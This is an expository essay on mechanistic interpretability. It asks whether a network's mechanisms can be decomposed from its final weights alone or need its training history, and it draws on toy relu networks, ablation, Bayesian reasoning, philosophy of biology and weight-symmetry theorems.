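# Whether a neural network's mechanisms can be read from its final weights without its training history

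## Weights, mechanisms and what the weights leave open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers choose the form of the function and the procedure for fitting the weights to data, but not the resulting values, and the finished weights have no labels showing what each is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs by examining its weights and the intermediate values it produces. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with behavioural study, which treats the network as a black box and records only which outputs follow from which inputs.

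Researchers in this field mostly study trained networks. Some argue that a trained network can support several incompatible accounts of how it works, and that a record of its training would show which is right. Their argument depends on exactly what the final weights leave undetermined, and a very small network is enough to make that precise.

### Weights and training

The small network takes one number, x, and has two hidden units, simple processing elements that sit between input and output. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and then applies relu, a function that returns a positive number unchanged and returns zero for anything else. The network multiplies each unit's result by an outgoing weight and adds the two products. Both incoming weights are 1, and the outgoing weights are 2 and 4, so

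f(x) = 2 relu(x) + 4 relu(x) = 6 relu(x).

An input of 3 gives 18, and an input of −3 gives 0.

Training sets the network's weights. It starts from arbitrary weights and uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of training data. Gradient descent, the usual method, calculates for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The final weights are the values when training ends. The training history is the whole sequence of weights, together with the data and settings that produced it, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) credits two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo-2, with making studies of development possible, because their makers released intermediate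 checkpoints as well as the finished models.

Transformers, the networks behind current AI assistants, contain many layers of hidden units much like these two, along with attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Barez and colleagues explain that each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later components take as input. A transformer's internal state is therefore a sum of contributions from its components, just as 6 relu(x) is a sum of contributions from two hidden units.

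### Features, circuits and decompositions

Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes on a particular input. When x is 3, the activations of the two hidden units are 3 and 3. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a language model that may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" from the word "dog". A feature often corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of proportions across many activations, rather than to a single unit. In superposition, a network represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to some researcher, carries out one computation. A decomposition divides the network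 into parts and assigns a role to each.

Researchers disagree about what the parts should be. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: single neurons (hidden units), directions, entries in a dictionary that a second network learns, and nodes in a circuit. It attributes the loose usage to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concedes that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition. The choice of part affects results. In the experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits built from whole components stayed much the same across examples of a task but overlapped heavily between tasks. Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to a task and varied from one example to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs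 a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of part as a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

Even the two-unit network's parts can be counted in two ways. A researcher who treats hidden units as the parts will count two. Another who records activations will find that the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (3, 3) and so on all lie on one line, and will conclude that the network represents a single feature, relu(x), with a total effect of 6 on the output. Neither is mistaken, but they disagree about whether the network has one mechanism spread over two units or two mechanisms that do the same thing.

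### Behaviour does not fix the weights

People often conflate three separate issues when they call a network's mechanisms "underdetermined". Behaviour on tested inputs does not determine the weights, the weights alone do not determine a single way to decompose the network into mechanisms, and the weights do not fully record the training history that produced them.

Outgoing weights of 1 and 5 also give 6 relu(x), as does any other pair that adds up to 6, such as 9 and −3. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, worked out the general pattern for networks with one hidden layer that use the hyperbolic tangent instead of relu. Two units with the same incoming weight and bias (a constant added to a unit's input) can merge into one whose outgoing weight is the sum of theirs, and one unit can split into two in the same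 way. This is also true of relu units. With relu, doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the function unchanged, as Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They give a similar case for attention heads, where two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so many different pairs of matrices make the same head.

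Degeneracy is the presence of directions in which the weights can change without changing the loss, or while changing it unusually slowly. In the small network the line of outgoing weights that sum to 6 is one such direction. (The learning coefficient, a measure of how many directions the data effectively constrain, puts a number on the phenomenon.)

Limited testing makes it harder to tell mechanisms apart. If every test input is positive, for example, 6 relu(x) and 6x give identical outputs, but at x = −1 they give 0 and −6. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn in *You Are What You Eat* that this matters for AI safety, because two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs.

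That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests. It is much less serious for anyone who has the weights, because each setting of the weights defines exactly one function, whose value at −1 can be computed. The fact that many networks behave the same way does not show that any one of them is ambiguous.

### The weights do not fix one decomposition

The weights determine the network's output on every possible input and under every intervention. For example, if an experimenter forces the first unit's activation to 10 and the second's to 0, the small network will return 20. So when researchers say that final weights underdetermine a mechanism, they must mean that the weights leave open the choice of description, since no fact about the computation is missing.

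An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed this concept from statistics and tested whether the field's standards single out one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. In a single fixed network, they found several circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. They count two explanations as incompatible when both address the same behaviour and simplify the network by the same strategy, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They require the same strategy because a description of neurons and a description of whole layers can both be true.

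By that standard, the two accounts of the small network conflict only if their proponents have agreed on what counts as a part. They could adopt a rule that defines the parts. Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure that reduces all tanh networks computing the same function to one standard form, merging duplicate units in the process. Applying the same merging rule here would give one unit with an outgoing weight of 6. That description is simple and requires only the final weights, but it is unique only because of the rule, which discards the network's actual division of the weight into 2 and 4. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote the statistician Sumio Watanabe on singular learning machines, a class that includes neural networks, in which "the role of the parameter is not uniquely determined", so checking the parameter does not reveal whether the machine learned what its designer intended.

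### What ablation adds

Ablation, the field's standard experiment, means removing or replacing a component's output to see what depends on it. In the simplest version the experimenter sets an activation to zero. For x = 3 the small network gives these outputs:

| Intervention | Outgoing weights 2 and 4 | Outgoing weights 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 |
| First unit set to zero | 12 | 15 |
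| Second unit set to zero | 6 | 3 |
| Both units set to zero | 0 | 0 |

Ablation therefore distinguishes two networks that no test of inputs and outputs could tell apart, but it doesn't settle whether there is one mechanism or two. If there is one, zeroing the first unit damages a third of it, and if there are two, zeroing that unit removes a small mechanism entirely. Both accounts predict 12. Hu and colleagues describe the general difficulty as a difference between causal relevance and causal role, because an intervention can show that a component matters to a behaviour while remaining consistent with different accounts of what the component does. They propose stating the supposed role exactly enough that rival accounts predict different results.

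Applying the remedy to the two units settles part of the question. The claim that they are "one mechanism" is false if it means that they depend on each other, because changing one leaves the other's activation unchanged. It is true if it means only that they compute the same quantity and feed the same output. The final weights are enough to reach both conclusions, but they provide no reason to prefer one meaning of the phrase.

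The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing value. Instead of zero, an experimenter can use the component's average activation, or resample by using its activation from a different input. Replacing the first unit's 3 with 1, its value on an input of 1, gives 2 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 14, where zeroing gave 12. In real models the difference can be much larger. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the margin. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing had removed a steady signal that the answer depended on,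 and there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about the particular city.

A second experiment by Yavuz is closer to the two-unit case. Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as a riddle whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba, and overwrote 12 neurons with their activations from the first step alone. This usually shifted the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one. Where it did, non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons could each cause the shift alone in 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. The models were small, and Yavuz identified these subsets from the models' scores without checking the text the models would generate. The two-unit network shows the same pattern. If the only test is whether its output at x = 3 exceeds 5, it passes with either unit removed, so each unit alone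 qualifies as a complete circuit.

### The weights do not fully record the history

Suppose an engineer keeps both incoming weights at 1 and trains only the outgoing weights, which start at 0. She trains the first unit by itself on data where the correct answer is 2 relu(x), until its outgoing weight reaches 2. Much later she freezes that weight, changes the correct answer to 6 relu(x), and trains the second unit, whose outgoing weight ends at 4 to make up the difference.

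A colleague starts the outgoing weights at −1 and 1 and trains both at once to fit 6 relu(x). The two units have equal activations on every input, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to each outgoing weight, and gradient descent changes both by the same amount at every step. Their sum must rise from 0 to 6, so each weight rises by 3, and they finish at 2 and 4.

The two networks are now identical, so no experiment on them could tell which engineer made which. Learning that one unit formed long before the other would not change the ablation results, but it would explain the division. In the engineer's network, the 2 and the 4 correspond to two successive requirements in the data, while in her colleague's they are left over from arbitrary starting values. This history would give someone a reason, not contained in the final weights, to count two mechanisms in the first network and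 one in the second. Someone who counts mechanisms by what they now compute could accept the same history and still give both networks the same count.

The toy case cannot show how much history real networks lose in this way, which has to be studied empirically. *Position* (2026) reports that intermediate checkpoints predicted a model's final memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models did, and takes this as a sign that the course of training contains information that comparisons of endpoints miss. However, because the comparison was with smaller models, it leaves open whether the same information could be read from the large model's own final weights.

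## The argument from training history and what it would have to show

The engineer who trained her two units one after the other had a reason to count two mechanisms, even though her finished network was identical to her colleague's. Several researchers believe that similar reasons exist for real networks, and that anyone who studies only the final weights will miss them. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, named this neglect of training in the title of her 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*. She compares it to biology before Darwin, when Europeans thought a bird that fed a cuckoo chick was a generous host because they did not know how the cuckoo's habits had evolved.

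Put together from her work and that of others, the argument runs like this:

1. Several incompatible decompositions of a finished network can fit its behaviour and the results of the experiments that researchers run on it.
2. Those decompositions often differ in what they imply about training, such as which structure formed first, or which behaviour improved when it formed.
3. Checkpoints show what happened in training.
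4. A decomposition that fits what happened is more likely to describe how the network works now than a rival that does not fit.
5. Training history can therefore show which decomposition is right when the final weights alone do not.

Premise 3 is the least controversial, and the other premises need more support, but the checkpoints are often unavailable. Saphra said in a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, that companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

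### Why a finished network might mislead

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that networks with equal training performance can behave differently on other inputs, and they attribute the difference to the networks' internal algorithms and representations. They conclude that researchers must study the structure a network has learned as well as its test results, and must understand how the training data shaped that structure. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. However, it concerns networks with different weights, so it doesn't show that a single network supports two decompositions, and they don't claim that choosing between decompositions requires a training history. The exhaustive searches by Méloux and colleagues are better support for premise 1.

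Saphra lists ways in which a structure's past could make it look more or less important than it is. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having lost an earlier function. It may depend on something that formed before it, as complex eyes depended on simple light sensing. Structures may compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its sight. Or a structure may never have had a function and be only a side effect of training. She argues that vestigial structures are plausible in language models because early and late training differ so much. The models first behave like simple tables of which words follow which, and only later show grammatical patterns.

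Saphra doubts that ablation always reveals whether a structure still matters. Experimenters can often make only slight changes to particular units, which may miss interactions between them. The changes also put the network into states that did not occur in training, and it may then behave erratically whether or not the altered part was important. In a later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, she describes an attention head that the network no longer uses but that has become entangled with other parts, some of which generate noise while others cancel it. Removing the head would do damage even though the head contributes nothing useful.

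A variant of the two-unit network shows how this could happen. It has three units with incoming weights of 1 and outgoing weights of 6, 5 and −5. For x = 3 it returns 18 + 15 − 15 = 18, as before. Zeroing the unit with weight 5 cuts the output to 3, and zeroing the unit with weight −5 raises it to 33, so single ablations suggest that both units are important. Zeroing both leaves the output at 18, because they only cancel each other. If the unit with weight 5 was useful early in training and the unit with weight −5 grew later to offset it, then the unit with weight 5 is vestigial in Saphra's sense.

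The example supports her warning, but another ablation on the same finished network exposes the problem. The difficulty is the number of ablations to try. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. An experimenter could use a checkpoint from before the cancelling unit grew to identify the right pair, which is a large practical advantage, but the final weights also contain the information needed to find it.

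Saphra also describes the opposite error. Ablation may suggest that a structure is unimportant even though the network needed it earlier in training to reach its final solution, much as an animal might need webbing for gliding before its descendants could evolve wings. But the ablation result is still correct about the finished network, and is misleading only if taken as evidence about training.

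She writes in The Gradient that watching training is not enough to establish causal claims. Those require interventions, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. Other claims need no training history, such as the claim that particular neurons activate when a certain property is present. She proposes that researchers apply whatever analysis they use on the final model to several earlier checkpoints too, which would take little extra effort.

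### Three strengths of the claim

"Interpretability needs training history" can mean at least three things. The strong claim is that history is necessary because some questions about how a network works can't be answered from its final weights alone. The middle claim is that history provides evidence that can make one decomposition of the network more probable than another. The weak claim is only that history makes the search for mechanisms easier by helping researchers decide where to look.

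Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, make the weak claim and hope for something much closer to the strong one. They propose to study networks through phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in structure during training. In its "mundane" form, the programme would detect these transitions and trace each one to a subset of the weights, showing researchers when and where to apply other tools. In its "profound form", it would treat the sequence of transitions as a transcript of how the network was built. The idea comes from logic, where one model of computation can identify a program with the record of how it was built from basic parts by fixed rules. Each transition would correspond to one rule, and the "program" of a trained network would combine this transcript with other learned knowledge that is less universal and more perceptual.

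The analogy supports the strong claim less than it seems to. In the logical case the program and its transcript are the same object, so anyone who has the finished program can see how it was constructed. If the same were true of networks, their final weights would be enough. But the two engineers produced identical weights by different histories, so a network's transcript contains information that its weights do not. It has yet to be shown that this information concerns how the network works now.

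Hoogland and colleagues describe four ways their proposal could fail. Transitions might be too infrequent, with most important structures forming gradually. They might happen almost constantly, with no effective way to sort them. They might be so large, each involving most of the model, that researchers have to reinterpret the whole network every time. Or they might be so isolated that understanding each one never adds up to understanding the final model. Hoogland and colleagues answer only the worry about size in any detail, citing experiments in which models performed very well although training could adjust them along only a few directions. Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the proposal favourably but was not convinced that phase transitions should be its central object. She also noted that singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the proposal, describes an ideal form of statistical inference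 whose relation to gradient descent is still unclear.

Even supporters of the programme may not need a complete training history. When a reader asked whether an algorithm could be seen forming before its transition, Daniel Murfet, one of the programme's authors, guessed that examining the network at the transition would be enough to make sense of the structure, without rewinding training to watch it form step by step. If he is right, a few well-chosen checkpoints could replace the full sequence. But the final weights alone would still not be enough if later training obscures what was visible at the transition.

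In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe models as snapshots of evolving processes, and they want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour instead of why it gave a particular output. An account of the process can apply to every model the process produces, whereas a circuit found in one set of weights may be specific to that set. They say most mechanistic interpretability neglects the ultimate causes of the structures it finds. One of their examples is neurons that respond to a single class of image, which seemed useful but turned out to be left over from early training. Saphra, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that most of her colleagues try to work out how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise observes that the field has prioritised describing mechanisms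 over explaining why they form.

The strong claim is almost trivially true for questions about why a behaviour developed, because answering them requires evidence from the training history. It doesn't follow that the same evidence is needed to find out what the finished network computes, or how.

Two examples in Saphra's essay are closer to the middle claim. The first concerns language models that give similar internal representations to words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. These models may group words hierarchically, with phrases inside phrases, or they may have learned only which words tend to occur together, like "football" and "match", since such words are often grammatical neighbours. Saphra finds the hierarchical account more credible for some models because they encode local information early in training and learn long-distance relations more easily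 when these can be built on short, familiar phrases. The evidence about long-distance relations is stronger, since a model that tracked only co-occurrence would presumably also learn local patterns early.

In the other example, Saphra's co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points and found that the results fell into clusters, which handled new inputs differently. The team suspected that each run had become trapped in one region of the loss surface (the loss pictured as a landscape over all possible weights). But one cluster might have been an earlier stage on the way to the other, reached by slower runs. Across several checkpoints, models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it, although some other models moved to the better cluster. The history therefore supported the trapping hypothesis. Both hypotheses were about training,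 so a record of training could be expected to help choose between them. It is harder to use such a record to choose between rival decompositions of one finished network.

### Whether history could be necessary

Suppose researchers have two decompositions, A and B, of the same finished network. If A and B predict different results for some experiment on that network, the weights determine the result, so the experiment would decide between them, though it might be impractical to find or run. If they predict the same result for every possible experiment, nothing about what the network computes distinguishes them. Training history could then be a reason to prefer one only under a criterion that refers to history, such as a rule that structures which formed separately count as separate parts. The strong claim is therefore true of present mechanisms only if we define a mechanism partly by its past.

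That decision need not be arbitrary. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. They point out that biologists treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity when they study a brain circuit, and as the product of a further mechanism when they study ion channels, and that neither description is more correct. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which depends on what the researcher is trying to do. A researcher who wants to prevent a behaviour in the next training run has good reason to pick out parts that form separately, while one who wants to switch the behaviour off in an existing model needs parts that can be switched off separately, and these may be different parts.

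Biderman and colleagues argue that if the individual neurons in a mechanism keep changing, a description in terms of particular neurons is at the wrong level, and that a scientific theory should use descriptions that stay the same. Checkpoints and repeated runs can show which descriptions are stable. But a description of particular neurons may be accurate for one model when it is examined, even if it is useless for the next model.

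### Origin and present role

Premise 4 moves from how a structure arose to what it does now, so one could object that it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of drawing a conclusion from origin alone. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) explains that the history of a claim may be informative but need not determine whether the claim is true. The textbook fallacy is about beliefs, but a similar mistake is easy to make about networks. Someone might observe that a component formed while a model was learning grammar and conclude that it handles grammar in the finished model.

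A trait's origin can be a poor guide to its current function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives the example of feathers, which might first have spread because of their role in mating displays, later helped to regulate body temperature, and later still made good surfaces for controlling flight. On this account, a biologist who knew only the origin of feathers would be wrong about what modern birds use them for. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for such changes.

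Philosophers of biology disagree about what it means for a part to have a function, and their disagreement closely resembles this one. On Larry Wright's account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Later philosophers tied this idea to natural selection, so that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Robert Cummins instead analysed a function as a part's contribution to some capacity of the whole system. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood because that is how it contributes to delivering oxygen. In a neural network, a part's function would depend on its history under Wright's account, but under Cummins's the final weights contain everything relevant to it.

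The usual definition of mechanistic interpretability among its practitioners supports Cummins's view. *Mechanistic?* (2024), by Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gives a narrow technical definition of the field as the search for causal mechanisms that explain some or all of the change from a network's input to its output. Nothing in that definition refers to training, so a proponent of the strong claim has to amend it or argue that the causal mechanisms can't be found without the training history.

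One advantage of the historical notion is that it allows for malfunction. A heart with a hole in it is still supposed to pump blood, according to the selection accounts, while for Cummins it lacks that function. Similarly, a record of what training rewarded could support the claim that a component is failing at its job, which a list of its present effects could not. But critics object that the historical notion is too vague about when a trait gains or loses a function. Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory responds by focusing on the recent past. A researcher with checkpoints would face the same difficulty, since they could assign a component different functions depending on whether they used an early checkpoint or a late one.

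Some philosophers accept both notions of function, using one to explain why a trait is present and the other to explain what it contributes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ron Amundson and George Lauder argue that palaeontologists must analyse fossils in Cummins's way because they usually cannot recover what selection favoured in extinct species. Anyone studying a model whose makers kept the checkpoints private is in much the same position.

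The best defence of the argument from training history is that premise 4 is only about what is more likely. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* restricts the fallacy to cases where the origin is irrelevant to the claim, and in a network the origin is often relevant. Gradient descent changes a weight according to its effect on the loss at that moment, so a structure that grew while one behaviour was improving probably contributed to that behaviour, and may well still do so. Saphra told Quanta Magazine something similar, that if a structure is responsible for a function, one might expect the two to arise together.

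The objection does not apply to the weak claim. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which evidence supports it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* notes that philosophers dispute whether this distinction is clear. A checkpoint used only to choose which pair of units to ablate belongs to discovery, and the ablation provides the justification. The middle claim, however, requires training history to provide some of the justification.

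### Training history as evidence

Probability theory makes the middle claim precise. Let A and B be rival decompositions, W what researchers have learned from the final weights so far, and H what they then observe in the training history. By Bayes' rule,

odds of A against B, given W and H = (odds of A against B, given W) × P(H | A, W) / P(H | B, W).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the observed history if A is right divided by its probability if B is right. Both probabilities take into account what is known from the weights. The history favours A if the ratio is above 1 and B if it is below 1.

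Saphra's example in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* has this structure. The prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with markings unique to each female. Early scientists assumed the markings were camouflage, but the naturalist Charles Swynnerton thought they helped the bird tell its own eggs from those of the parasitic cuckoo finch. If he was right, nesting species that spread to islands without such parasites should gradually lose the intricate markings on their eggs. The camouflage theory gives no particular reason to expect this. Ornithologists have observed the loss, so the likelihood ratio favours Swynnerton's explanation.

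Suppose that, according to A, a group of attention heads in a network checks grammar, while according to B, those heads do something else and other parts of the network handle grammar. After tests on the final weights, B is twice as probable as A, so the odds of A against B are 0.5. All the numbers here are invented, and each row of the table is a separate case.

| Observation in the training history | Probability if A is right | Probability if B is right | Likelihood ratio | New odds of A against B |
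|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heads form just as grammar improves, and little else changes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 3 |
| The heads form just as grammar improves, along with many other structures | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| The loss falls fastest early in training | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |

The coincidence raises the probability of A from one third to three quarters if little else changes, but only to 37.5 per cent if many structures form at once. The early fall in the loss does not help resolve the researchers' dispute, because both decompositions predict it equally well.

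The ratio is also 1 for the two-unit network. Two people can disagree about whether it contains one mechanism or two and still expect the same training history, if both are describing only what the network now computes. Learning that the units formed at different times changes the odds between their descriptions only if at least one description was partly a claim about how the units formed.

When the formula is applied to the strong claim, history has no effect on the odds. If researchers had worked out the result of every experiment on the final network, and A and B disagreed about any of them, one would already have a probability of zero, and no likelihood ratio could raise it. History can shift the odds only because, in practice, researchers have run a small fraction of the possible experiments. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also use posterior odds, but theirs compare regions of possible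 weights, such as one containing a simple solution and one containing a more complex and accurate solution. Those odds can't replace the odds between two descriptions of the same weights.

To assign real probabilities, a researcher needs to know how often structures of a given kind form alongside the behaviours they support, and how often they do so by coincidence. Repeated training runs could supply some of this information, which is one reason Saphra regards random variation between runs as a useful tool. Without it, a researcher could easily notice a coincidence in the checkpoints and decide afterwards that A had predicted it. Biderman and colleagues praise research on memorisation in which the team stated its hypothesis about training before running the experiments, and doing the same would help here.

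### Four questions for the evidence

Any study that uses training history to explain a finished network can be held to four questions.

1. Do rival decompositions survive tests on the final network? If an ablation or a new input has already eliminated all but one, there is nothing left for history to settle.
2. Does the training history favour one of the survivors? It has to be more probable under one decomposition than under the other, and merely fitting the preferred account is not enough.
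3. Do later interventions or new inputs confirm the favoured decomposition? Without this step, a plausible story about the finished network may simply give way to a plausible story about its development.
4. Could the final weights have shown the same thing? If an affordable analysis of them would have done so, the study supports only the weak claim. If the analysis was possible in principle but nobody could have carried it out without knowing where to look, history may have been valuable evidence without being necessary. A confirming experiment on the finished network is itself a sign that the weights held the answer. If no analysis of the weights could have shown it, the study's authors need to explain what their rival decompositions disagreed about.

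## Mathematical results on equivalent weights and degeneracy

The two-unit network computes 6 relu(x) whether its outgoing weights are 2 and 4 or 1 and 5. For some kinds of network, mathematicians have worked out every setting of the weights that computes a given function. These results give limited support to the first premise of the argument from training history, that several incompatible decompositions can fit one finished network, because most of them concern what can be inferred about the weights from the function, and an interpretability researcher already has the weights.

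### Reordering, rescaling and changes of sign

Swapping two units in the same layer of a fully connected network doesn't change the network's function, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor also preserves the function. This rescaling doesn't work for tanh, because tanh curves. But since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the function unchanged.

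Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer of the same size compute the same function, swapping hidden units and changing signs will usually turn one into the other. As Farrugia-Roberts restates it, the theorem applies to irreducible networks, meaning those whose function no network with fewer hidden units could compute. An irreducible network with 10 hidden units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent settings of its weights, about 3.7 billion, which differ only in the order and signs of the units. Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel proved a similar result for tanh networks with several layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993). Their result excludes some coincidences, such as weights of exactly zero or weights whose ratio is a simple fraction, which a network with random weights almost never has.

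### Relu networks with several layers

Relu networks are harder to analyse because a unit's weights have no effect on the output while the unit returns zero. The graph of a relu network consists of flat pieces that meet at folds, where some unit switches on or off. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, used the folds to work back to the weights. If the network has two inputs, each first-layer unit makes a straight fold across the plane. A second-layer unit's fold bends wherever it crosses a first-layer fold, because the unit receives different signals on the two sides. The bends can therefore show which layer a fold belongs to, and the fold's position gives the unit's incoming weights up to scale.

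Phuong and Lampert's theorem covers networks with one output whose layers never get wider after the input and have at least two units each. For every such shape, they constructed a network whose weights can be worked out from its folds, up to swaps and rescaling. Any other network of that shape that computes the same function differs from it only in those two ways, leaving aside a negligible set of special cases. The paper's abstract calls these "the only function-preserving weight transformations", which is true of changes that work on every network of the shape, but a particular network may allow others. They describe a case in which too few folds cross to tell from the function which folds come from the first layer and which from the second.

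Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call these additional changes hidden symmetries. They proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, some region of weight space with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended the result to every shape with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. They also showed that the maximum number of independent weight changes that affect such a network's function is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output has 15 weights and biases and 4 hidden units, so at most 11 independent changes affect the function. Rescaling accounts for the other four, one for each hidden unit. None of these theorems covers the two-unit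 network, because it has a single input.

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common such regions are by testing 5,000 random settings of the starting weights for each network shape. With four layers of weights, 25 per cent of networks of width 5 had as many independent changes as possible, which suggests that they had no hidden symmetries. The share rose to 66 per cent at width 15. With six layers, it was 1 per cent at width 5 and 5 per cent at width 15. These figures may be slightly low, because the team tested a finite sample of inputs and could have missed changes that affect only rare inputs. More importantly, the networks were untrained, and the team left the effect of training to future work.

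The same paper describes how hidden symmetries arise. Some units never switch on for any input, so small changes to their weights do not affect the output. Two units in successive layers may never be active together, so the weight between them has no effect, however large it is. A later layer may also remove distinctions that earlier layers made. Or the activations that reach a layer may lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, so that some changes to the next layer's weights make no difference. A circuit diagram that included every large weight would include connections that never carry a signal. Recording which units are active together is enough to find these connections without a training history, though a checkpoint might show that a connection had once been used.

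### Redundant units

Sussmann's theorem doesn't apply to reducible tanh networks, in which some unit is redundant. Farrugia-Roberts lists the ways this can happen when there is one hidden layer. A unit may have an outgoing weight of zero, or an incoming weight of zero, which makes its output constant. Or two units may have the same incoming weight and bias, or the same with both signs flipped. The equivalent settings of a reducible network form a connected family rather than isolated points, so one can move continuously between any two of them without changing the function. If the function needs at most half the available units, a path of seven straight segments is always enough.

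The main step in these paths transfers a computation from one unit to a spare one, and it also works with relu. Suppose unit A has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 6, while both of unit B's weights are 0. Raising B's incoming weight to 1 has no effect on the output, because B's outgoing weight is still 0. A's outgoing weight can then fall from 6 to 0 while B's rises from 0 to 6, keeping their sum at 6. Finally, A's incoming weight can fall to 0. The output is 6 relu(x) throughout, but B now computes it instead of A. If a network drifted along such a path during training, a decomposition that named particular units would be accurate at one checkpoint and wrong at another, even though the network's outputs would be the same at both.

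Networks with random weights almost never have exact redundancy. But Farrugia-Roberts points out that training does not choose weights at random, and that networks close to a reducible one have nearly the same freedom to vary in their weights without changing their function.

His standard form removes this freedom from networks with one hidden layer by deleting or merging redundant units until none remain. Grillo and Montúfar showed that this is not enough for deeper relu networks. They constructed a region of weight space where the weights can vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function the network computes, even though no network of a smaller shape could compute that function. A unique standard form for such networks therefore needs some additional rule.

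### What equivalent weights imply for a decomposition

The theorems matter a great deal for reconstructing a secret network by querying it, but much less for decomposing a network whose weights are known. Even when only one setting of the weights fits the network's outputs (apart from swaps and rescaling), the theorems don't divide that setting into mechanisms.

Equivalent settings provide a useful check on a proposed decomposition. Suppose we rank the units of the small network by the size of their incoming weights. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 moves that unit to the top of the ranking, but it still contributes 2 relu(x) to the output, and zeroing it has the same effect as before. The ranking is therefore partly arbitrary. Ranking units by the product of their incoming and outgoing weights avoids this problem because the rescaling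 leaves that product unchanged.

Changing the outgoing weights from 2 and 4 to 1 and 5 also preserves the function and changes the description, since the first unit now supplies a sixth of the output instead of a third. But here the new description reflects a real difference between the networks, which ablation can detect. "The first unit supplies a third" correctly describes the original network, although it is arbitrary as an explanation of the function 6 relu(x).

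Whether equivalent weights are a problem therefore depends on what a decomposition is for. If it is meant to explain how any network computes the function, or to hold for other networks with the same behaviour, it should exclude anything that differs between equivalent settings. If it is meant to describe one set of weights, supporting the first premise requires rival descriptions of those weights, such as the multiple circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in a single fixed network. Counting other settings that produce the same behaviour does not provide such descriptions.

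### Degeneracy and the learning coefficient

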